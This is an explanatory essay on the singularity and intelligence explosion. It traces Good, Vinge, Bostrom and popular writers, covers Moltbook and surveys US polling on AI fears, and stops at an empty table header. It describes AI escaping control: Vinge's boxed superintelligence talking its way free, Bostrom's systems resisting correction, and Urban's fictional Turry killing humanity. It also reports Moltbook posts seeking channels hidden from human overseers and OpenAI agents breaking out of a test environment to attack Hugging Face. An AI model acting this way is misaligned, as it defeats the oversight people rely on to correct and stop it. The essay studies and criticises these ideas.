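# Crossing the singularity alone or with AI: the intelligence explosion in popular writing and in forecasting

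## What the singularity and the intelligence explosion mean

The singularity is the supposed point at which machine-driven change outruns human understanding and control. The usual reason for expecting it is an intelligence explosion, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the work of improving AI, each improvement makes them better at that work, and progress speeds up sharply. "Singularity" entered the discussion through a mathematician's remark about technology in general, and "intelligence explosion" through a statistician's argument about machines that design machines. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas in 1993, and people have used the terms loosely ever since, often as synonyms. This loose usage matters when asking whether humanity should meet the singularity alone or with AI's help, because the various claims made with these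 terms imply different dangers and leave different amounts of time to act.

### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" in this sense comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and did early work on computing machines. In *John von Neumann*, published the year after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue".

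The only record of the remark is one sentence, paraphrased by Ulam in a passage about von Neumann's conversation and opinions. It does not mention machine minds. The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity, in the sense that matters for growth models, is a point at which a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. Strictly, an "essential" singularity is a point near which a function does not approach any value, not even infinity. Nobody can now tell whether von Neumann meant "essential" technically, but a breakdown of the old patterns fits the remark better than growth without limit does.

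### Good's argument

The intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for it:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
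2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

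The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth, which Good presents as certain, does not. Building one better machine does not guarantee an explosion, which also requires that the gains continue over later generations without shrinking too fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point against Good by name in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They note that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs into a bottleneck.

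Good also asked for more than he needed, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to start the process. His earlier versions of the argument start with less capable machines. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at IBM in December 1958, describes a machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, that is only "good enough" and that people put to work on designing a better one. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) starts lower still, with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger and far more economical design.

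Good's argument relies heavily on the step from baby to Newton being small. He believed that the gap between ordinary human ability and something far beyond it was narrow and cheap to cross. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden objected that nobody needs a machine as clever as a man, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that for double the cost such a machine could probably be ultraintelligent. He also responded to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, saying that the machine could improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it has none. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000.

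The documentary film-maker James Barrat looked into Good's life for a book on AI risk. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he remarks that people who quote Good's famous passage usually drop the proviso about docility, and that they also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. With both restored, the passage reads as a wager. Good put the machine's worth at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, but added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative.

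The proviso is also circular, because Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, and that advice is useful only if the machine is already honest and willing. In 1959 he had instead emphasized the machines' aims. He thought the outcome could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He did not explain how to do that. He later became less confident. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because competition between nations would keep people from stopping the machines.

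Turing voiced the worry before Good did. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and that even if people could still switch it off at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. The warning does not include the loop, in which the machine uses its intelligence to make more intelligence.

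### What Vinge added

Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, gave the singularity its modern meaning in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He quoted Ulam's account of von Neumann, as well as Good, and found both incomplete. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence was essential to the singularity, and that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its consequences. Vinge argued that Good's machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

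Vinge's own contribution was the idea of a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He had noticed it as a science-fiction writer. Writers in the genre had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future, and soon. They felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge explained this by analogy with evolution. Animals solve new problems about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Vinge did not think speed was the most important difference, however. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would add up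 to any human insight. "Strong" superhumanity would differ in kind, though he admitted that he could not say precisely how.

He listed four ways to get there:

- someone builds a computer that is superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
- the links between people and computers grow so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
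- biologists improve the human intellect directly.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a very steady rate for decades. On that basis, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The last two routes keep people involved. Vinge wrote at length about the machine-assisted route, which he called "intelligence amplification". He expected it to be easier than building an artificial mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. One of his proposals was to let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, but he gave up that hope by the end of the essay. An informal reviewer pointed out that amplifying a few individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that a newly created being might be more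 benign than an amplified human, because millions of years of deadly competition have shaped humans.

Vinge was blunter than Good about control. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results after inspection. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he was sure to think of "helpful advice" that would also free him. Vinge thought rules built into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. A legal ban, he argued, would merely ensure that somebody else built such a machine first. The prisoner argument is about minds and, if it is right, applies to any jailer. The other two are claims about politics,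 and Vinge offered little support for them beyond how much the winner stood to gain. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, much as a small push decides where an avalanche starts.

### Kurzweil's curves and Yudkowsky's three schools

The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the word "singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that technological progress tends to be exponential over long periods, multiplying by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, because better technology helps people improve it further, as when engineers use better computers to design the next ones. He extended this curve to predict when computers would match a human brain, and when they would match all human brains together. He expected people to merge with their machines along the way. However, an exponential curve never reaches infinity and looks much the same at every point, so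 the forecaster has to choose which threshold on it to call the singularity.

By 2007, the word "singularity" covered several theories. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a post that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He gave each school a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
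|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make a future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after its creation is wholly unpredictable | Vinge |
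| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, up to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims support one another, but the strong ones are contradictory, as Yudkowsky showed with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose that a forecaster extends this law to 2099 and assumes that smarter-than-human AI arrives before then. A strong believer in accelerating change accepts the figure. A strong believer in the event horizon objects that nobody can know it, because the forecaster would have to predict what smarter minds will do. A strong believer in the intelligence explosion thinks the figure is far too low, because once machines design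 the chips, progress runs at the speed of transistors, and a curve based on human engineers' work no longer applies.

Few writers fit the scheme neatly. Vinge based his date on a hardware trend, took his mechanism from Good, and drew only his conclusion from the idea of a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He then spent several pages discussing what superhuman minds would be like, which is inconsistent with the strong claim that nothing past the horizon can be predicted.

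### Bostrom and the control problem

Good mentioned control only in a subordinate clause, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave it most of a book, *Superintelligence* (2014). His "control problem" is the question of how the people who build a superintelligence can keep it from acting against them, given that it would plan, persuade and invent better than they do. He divided the possible answers into two groups. Builders can limit what the system can do, for instance by confining it or by installing tripwires that shut it down, or they can shape its goals. Limits are open to the problem that Vinge's prisoner illustrates. Shaping the goals has to succeed early, because a system with the wrong goals and enough power has reason to resist correction.

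*Machine Smart*, a review of Bostrom's book in Issues in Science and Technology, sums up its conclusion as "We better be damn careful what kind of intelligent machines we build." Kurzweil's readers could argue about when the singularity would arrive, but Bostrom made safety the first concern. His case for starting work on safety holds even if the machines are decades away, as long as the problem is hard enough to take that long to solve.

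### What "intelligence explosion" means now

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treated "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This is Good's sense, which defines the process by its outcome, in which machines outclass people.

Much of the current debate instead uses "intelligence explosion" to refer to speed, with years of AI progress happening within months because AI systems do the research. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good also defined "explosive" by speed, as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and he expected medicine to make giant strides every month. People within the AI profession now use the phrase too. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote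 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

Some economists use a far stricter definition. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a mathematical singularity. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that AI systems can speed up by themselves, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

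An invented example shows how these senses differ. Suppose AI capabilities double once a year on some agreed scale. If AI systems doing AI research cut the doubling time to one month for six months, before progress returns to its old pace, six years of progress happen in those six months. This is an explosion in the sense of speed, though people may or may not be outclassed by the end of it, and capabilities are still finite. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting with twelve months, then six, then three. The times add up to 24 months, by which point the model has passed through infinitely many doublings. No real machine does that, so some limit must take hold before that date. A person can therefore reject the infinite explosion as impossible and still expect the fast one next year. The term "intelligence explosion", used without qualification,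 is best kept for its loosest common meaning, a sharp speed-up of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research.

"Recursive self-improvement" also has several meanings. Here it means the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who credit Yudkowsky with popularizing the term, found that some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover nearly every technology. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, and still others require that the improvement accelerate. In the sense used here, the process could lead to an explosion, but it could also run for years and yield steady or slowing progress. Much depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes an AI system to help build its successor.

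### Levels, dates and control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Authors disagree about how much work counts as "most" and whether the standard is an average person or an expert, so two forecasters can expect the same technical progress and still predict AGI years apart. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is an older term for the same thing.

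Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly the human level to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" refer to the length of that period. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI arrives. Someone with a long timeline may expect a fast takeoff, say AGI in 2060 and superintelligence a month later. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 may think superintelligence will take another twenty years. Good already had a view on takeoff in 1959. He guessed that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared some critical size, so the transition from having no very good machines to having a great many would be very short. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

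Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Human control means that people keep the power to direct, correct or stop AI systems. One can exist without the other, because people may be unable to stop an aligned system, and may be able to control a badly aligned one, at least while it is weak. In an AI-guided transition, AI systems advise on, manage or take over the main decisions on the way to superintelligence. The transition becomes a handover if they take decisive power in a way that people could not reverse. The difference between guidance and handover can be small. In 1962 Good wanted a single machine oracle for the whole world, under the control of the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect to each other.

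## How popular writing presents the singularity as a crossing

Good and Vinge wrote mostly for specialists. Bloggers, company heads and reporters have since presented their idea to a wider audience, usually as a crossing in which humanity passes a line and cannot return. They disagree about whether humanity has already passed the line and about what is on the other side. Few of them ask what assumptions readers accept when they picture a line.

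### A tripwire and a balance beam

In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban began a two-part series on AI for his site Wait But Why. Urban (2015) explained in *The AI Revolution* that the first part had taken him three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading. On the day the second part came out, Ryan, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the first already had 22,000 shares on social media, and predicted that the series would be the standard popular introduction to AI risk for a few years. Guan (2015) recommended the series to laypeople in *Wait But Why*, published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies.

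Urban describes the crossing in the second part, also on Wait But Why. He starts with a staircase of intelligence on which chimpanzees stand a little below people. A machine two steps above people would outclass them as thoroughly as they outclass chimpanzees, so nobody can know what it would do. He then imagines intelligence rising gradually through evolution until some species can build such a machine. He calls that level a "tripwire", and says that hitting it sets off an explosion that decides the future of all living things. Borrowing from Bostrom to explain what follows, he pictures every species walking along a balance beam. Almost all so far have fallen off into extinction, which is permanent. Superintelligence would make it possible to fall off the other side, into immortality, which is also permanent. Urban expects it to knock humanity off one side or the other, so he thinks people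 should be asking only when they will hit the tripwire and on which side they will land.

Urban's staircase implies that nobody can know what the machine would do. That does not fit well with his beam, which assumes that the machine's arrival has only two likely results. He cites a survey in which AI experts gave, on average, a 17 per cent chance to a roughly neutral outcome from human-level AI, but he sets this aside, guessing that the figure for superintelligence would be lower.

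Urban illustrates the bad side with a story. Robotica, a start-up with fifteen employees, builds a machine called Turry that practises writing one marketing note by hand. Turry gets better at improving itself, and one day it asks for more samples of casual English. The staff know their competitors are close behind, so they break a company rule and connect Turry to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone is dead, and Turry is covering the Earth with stacks of the same note. His point is that Turry kept the goal its builders gave it and never turned evil. It killed people because they threatened that goal and because it could use their atoms.

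The story explains well how a harmless-looking goal could become lethal, and it corrects the film cliché of the hateful robot. As a forecast, it depends on one small firm building the machine, the leap in its abilities going unnoticed, no other AI of similar strength existing, and nobody having time to respond between the first sign of trouble and the end. Together these conditions turn a long and messy development into a single crossing. If the change took years, or if several comparable systems existed, people would probably see smaller failures first.

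### A horizon nobody notices

Ten years later, in June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that begins by announcing that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing, not even light, can escape. According to standard physics, someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon. The comparison therefore suits Altman's attempt to explain why the world still looks normal. He writes that people still die of disease, that robots do not yet walk the streets, and that each new ability amazes people for a while before they take it for granted. He describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical to someone looking forward and flat to someone looking back.

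Altman's images of a curve and a horizon conflict, because his curve, like Kurzweil's, has no special point, while a horizon is a special point beyond which every path leads to the centre. He uses the horizon to suggest inevitability and the curve to reassure, but his advice needs neither image. He says the world should first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. This advice is only worth giving if people can still fail to follow it, and people who take the alignment problem seriously do not expect a failure to solve it to be gentle.

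In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. The accusation is fair as a complaint about emphasis. Altman does name the safety problem, but as an item in a plan, and by using the word "gentle" in his title he assumes that the plan succeeds.

Altman's claim about self-improvement is more modest than his opening. He describes people using AI to do AI research faster, distinguishes this from a system that rewrites its own code unaided, and calls it a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2025) dropped some of that caution when it told readers that Altman had placed humanity past the horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself", a definition he had not given.

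Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has announced the singularity several times. Early in January 2026, as xAI closed a funding round of 20 billion dollars, he said on a podcast that the world had entered it and that it was a point of no return, like an event horizon, according to LaPresse (2026). At the end of that month he saw only its "very early stages" in a social network for AI agents. In July he wrote that "We are in the Singularity". Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric cars, compared the January statements with his record. In 2024 Musk had predicted AGI by 2025, and when 2025 passed without it he moved the date to 2026. Electrek suspected him of tying his car company Tesla to the excitement about AI while its sales were falling. Whatever his motive, a run of missed forecasts is a good reason to give the next one little weight.

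Altman returned to the subject in a July 2026 interview, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). AI agents from OpenAI had just broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, a director at the research firm Info-Tech, disagreed with Altman. He thought a singularity would need machines that escape control, set their own goals and sustain themselves. These agents were still working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

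In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) cited Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, who had placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity, which implies that the summit is still ahead. In November, Musk again welcomed the world to the singularity and said that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived. He was responding to Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, who had announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) pointed out that Musk did not name the model he had in mind or offer specific evidence.

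The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports one user's reply that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. LeCun is right that machine ability is very uneven, which is evidence against the claim that superintelligence has fully arrived. But uneven ability could still be dangerous, since a system could do great harm with code long before it could drive.

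Altman's essay and Musk's November post are seventeen months apart. These announcements make sense together only if the singularity is a long period rather than a single moment. They are also very hard to refute, because if crossing the horizon feels like nothing, a normal-looking world is not evidence against the claim that people have crossed it.

### What the image conveys and what it leaves out

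The crossing image correctly conveys that some mistakes can't be undone. People usually make a technology safe by trial and error, which fails when the first serious error is irreversible. Extinction is permanent by definition, and so is a handover of power to AI systems. Urban's warning that humanity has "one and only one shot" conveys this faster than a definition of existential risk. It also implies that the useful work comes before the event.

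A related image, the closing window, adds a deadline. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) reported for Axios that September on a warning from Hinton, Bengio and others about automated AI research. A closing window suggests that people still have time to act, whereas readers who picture a horizon already behind them can only hope for the best. In both cases, the worry is that people will lose the chance to steer.

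Readers who think of the singularity as a line to cross can easily overlook what happens before it. *Is This the Singularity?*, an explainer from autumn 2026 in the newsletter Telling the Future, handles this unusually well because it takes the physics seriously. Differences in gravity would pull a traveller apart before they reached a black hole's singularity. The author is less worried about the singularity than about "the forces that could tear us apart before we get there", such as large numbers of capable agents attacking banks or the internet itself. Such attacks don't require superintelligence or a point of no return.

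News stories can also obscure how unfinished the process is, partly through the order of their material. Axios opened its August story by saying that the technology had reached a threshold, and ended it by saying that AI's builders increasingly believe they have passed an event horizon. In between, it reported that the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement and that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. It added that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies must reorganize their work and governments must build expertise. Someone who reads only the opening and the ending would think a crossing had taken place and miss that the research is only partly automated.

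In two other explainers from the same autumn, the framing is also more dramatic than the content. In *AI*, a column for Arab News, Majid Rafizadeh asks in the headline whether the technology is humanity's greatest opportunity or its most dangerous gamble, but in the text he calls the extreme scenarios speculative and writes that there is no evidence that human extinction is inevitable. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) introduces recursive self-improvement with a future in which humans are first an obstacle and then gone. Its interviewee, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, is calmer. He thinks that anyone with a firm timetable is "deluded or selling something", though he grants that some of the boldest expectations of 10 or 15 years ago have come true and that many leaders of AI companies believe they are close.

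### Moltbook and the machine "we"

In some versions of the story, the AI itself appears to speak. For a few days in early 2026, many people thought this had really begun to happen.

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created an AI agent, a program that acts on its owner's behalf. It ran on the owner's computer and could manage calendars, browse the web, read files and send messages. He first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, and finally OpenClaw. In late January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where only agents were meant to post, comment and vote while people watched. He had written the code with his agent, and he wanted a place where bots could spend their spare time "with their own kind". Owners sent their agents there, usually after giving them a few personality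 traits.

Much of what AI agents posted on the network was harmless. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) describes tips on automating Android phones, a complaint about a bot's owner and a post from a bot that claimed to have a sister. There was also a religion, Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt. Other posts were closer to manifestos about "overthrowing" humans. The post that caused the most alarm called for private spaces where neither the server nor any human could read agents' messages to each other.

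Prominent people reacted within days. On 30 January Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, said "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah". A day later Musk added his remark about the singularity's very early stages. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and a former head of AI at Tesla, called Moltbook the most incredible thing resembling a science-fiction takeoff that he had seen recently. Others compared it to Skynet, the machine that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

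On Monday 2 February the security company Wiz published a review of Moltbook, which Huamani (2026) summarized for the Associated Press in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. Anyone who inspected the page's source could see secret access keys. Gal Nagli of Wiz obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site. He could also edit any post and read private messages and owners' email addresses. He told the operators and helped them fix the flaws. By that Thursday Moltbook was listing more than 1.6 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, or more than 90 agents per owner. Nagli had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If those accounts were still in the total, they made up more than half of it.

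Karpathy came to call the site a "dumpster fire". Nagli concluded that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a given post. Huamani reported that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI, and Ma reported that some of the most sensational posts might come from people or from bots that people had prompted. Neither traced a particular manifesto to a human author. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the site probably mixed human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that a human had chosen.

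When a text has AI speak as "us", there are at least four possible explanations. A person may have typed it. A person may have told an agent what to write. An agent may have written it without being told what to say, using the personality its owner gave it and phrases it learned from fiction. Or a system may have written it to express a lasting aim of its own. The words could be identical in all four cases, but "us" would refer to anyone with intentions towards humanity only in the last. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thought the third explanation was enough to account for Moltbook. The agents had trained on Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an instruction to post something would produce a Reddit comment full of AI clichés.

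Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the text. Records of the owner's instructions would help, as would tests of whether the same model keeps its aim under a different personality and acts on it unprompted. Readers of a self-published manifesto in which a machine offers humanity its company normally have none of this evidence. Moltbook is therefore very weak evidence of a common will among machines. It is better evidence of a more ordinary danger, that agents able to open their owners' files and send messages can do damage at scale without any agreement among them. Karpathy warned of this danger from the start, when he called the site a "computer security nightmare".

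### Five premises behind "alone or with us"

Put at its shortest, the machine's supposed offer is that humanity can cross the singularity alone or with us. Anybody who tries to choose between the two has already accepted five premises:

1. The crossing is inevitable.
2. There is one threshold.
3. Humanity acts as one.
4. AI is a single party with goodwill of its own.
5. There are only two options.

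Urban defends inevitability with a version of Vinge's argument about competition. He writes that so many governments, companies and other groups work on AI that one of them will eventually succeed. He added in 2015 that many of the techniques need little money, so development can go unobserved. This no longer holds, at least at the frontier, where training a leading model takes enormous computing infrastructure that is hard to hide. The rest of the argument supports the conditional claim that somebody will probably build superintelligence if it is possible and nobody stops them. It doesn't establish when that will happen or how prepared people will be. By the autumn of 2026, leaders and researchers at AI companies, including Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, were calling for a slower pace. A slowdown is much harder to achieve than to call for, but calling for one makes sense only if people can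 choose the pace.

The second premise fails under the definitions that journalists use. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Ma defines it as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control, and notes that Kurzweil defines it as a merger of human and artificial intelligence. These events could happen years apart, and any of them might never happen. For example, AI could speed up research enormously while people kept control of it. A defender of the single threshold can reply that only one line matters, the last moment at which people could still correct or stop the systems. That reply is reasonable, but it changes what people should look out for. A proof in mathematics or a lively forum for bots is little evidence of how close that moment is, because it depends on who can still switch off which systems.

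Popular writers present humanity as united mostly by using the word "we". In Altman's essay, it means everybody when "we" are past the event horizon, the whole industry when "we" are building a brain for the world, and OpenAI when "we" are a superintelligence research company. Each shift makes a project run by a few companies sound a little more like one shared by all of humanity. Urban writes that "we" have one shot at getting things right, but he also describes rivals "racing ahead at top speed" to beat one another. If he is right about the race, whoever wins it takes that shot on behalf of everyone else. The premise of a united humanity is still partly true of the consequences, because extinction would affect everyone alike, though lost jobs, new wealth and new power would not.

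The fourth premise claims both that there will be a single AI and that it will have goodwill toward us, and the usual arguments for one claim undermine the other. Urban, following Bostrom, gives a reason to expect a single AI: after a fast takeoff, the first superintelligence might be able to suppress every rival permanently. But in that account the machine has no goodwill of its own, only the goal its builders gave it, and Urban thinks almost any goal leads to disaster unless they chose it with great care. Kurzweil gives a reason to expect goodwill. He says AI will come from many different efforts and will grow into human bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". On that view, no separate AI is left to accompany humanity. Zittrain's description of recursive self-improvement adds another difficulty. If each AI may also revise what counts as "better" for its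 successor, then after a few generations the systems may differ greatly from today's, and even a sincere promise from today's systems would not bind them.

The last premise leaves out an obvious third option, which is not to cross, or not yet. People could also build AI for narrow purposes only, merge with it as Kurzweil hopes, or take different routes in different countries. Crossing "alone," in the plain sense, is hardly possible any more, because AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Crossing "with AI" is even vaguer, since it could involve any of the three kinds of system that Urban describes, following Bostrom. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues a broad goal in the world, deciding for itself how. People can ignore an oracle's answer, but after installing a sovereign they may have no important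 decisions left to make.

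## What the public fears, according to surveys

When pollsters offer Americans a list of possible harms from AI, most worry more about harms such as hacking and job losses than about human extinction, which popular writers usually put at the centre of the singularity story. The gap is wide, though about a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction. Nearly all recent surveys on these questions cover only the United States, where people are unusually worried. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports less concern in many of the 24 other countries it compares.

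### Which fears rank highest

The clearest ranking comes from a poll of 2,545 adults that ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos ran from 9 to 13 October 2026. The respondents came from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random, and some questions went to only half of them. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 per cent that it would increase inequality. The smallest share, 33 per cent, saw a high risk of extinction.

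The 62 per cent figure also concerns a loss of control, but a gradual one, in which people could come to depend on AI for their decisions without any machine turning against them. Almost twice as many Americans see a high risk of this as see a high risk of extinction.

Surveys that list different fears find different ones at the top. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what impact 1,320 adults, surveyed in June and July, expected AI to have over the next ten years. Of these, 69 per cent expected a negative impact on privacy and data security, 61 per cent on children's safety online, 58 per cent on jobs and 51 per cent on the accuracy of online news. The list did not include extinction. YouGov asked about technology in general and found 84 per cent concerned about misinformation, 83 per cent about privacy and 41 per cent about technology ending the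 human race.

Chapman University asks Americans every year about fears of all kinds. In the spring 2026 survey, AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) adds that AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships both made the top 25.

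People worry more about AI's effect on jobs across society than about losing their own. In an earlier wave of the Annenberg survey, in February and March, only 29 per cent of respondents worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, though another 30 per cent were not working.

All these rankings depend on what the pollsters chose to list. The polling company Civiqs also let people explain their answers in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which covers more than 10,000 Americans. The main reasons people gave for calling AI unsafe were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it and that nobody controls or regulates it enough. The last reason resembles the fear of losing control of AI, but it concerns present companies and governments as much as future machines.

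More people worry about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found the same order, though most people were worried about both.

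### Why polls on extinction disagree

The Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, conducted from 24 to 27 September 2026, found 73 per cent concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, a poll by ABC and its partners found that 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. Being concerned about a possible threat is different from seeing a high risk, so the 40-point gap probably does not reflect an equal shift in American opinion.

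Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity can reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are "somewhat concerned", since 5 per cent is a lot for such an outcome. They would probably not tell ABC that the risk is "high", so only Quinnipiac's headline figure would include them. That figure combines 38 per cent who were very concerned with 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. Most of the gap between the two polls disappears if the second group is left out.

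Two other polls show the same pattern. The research firm Public First asked people how likely AI was to destroy humanity, in a poll for the news site Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a 2025 poll about AI dominating humans, an outcome that people might survive.

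| Source | Dates and sample | Subject | Strongest answers | With the milder answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
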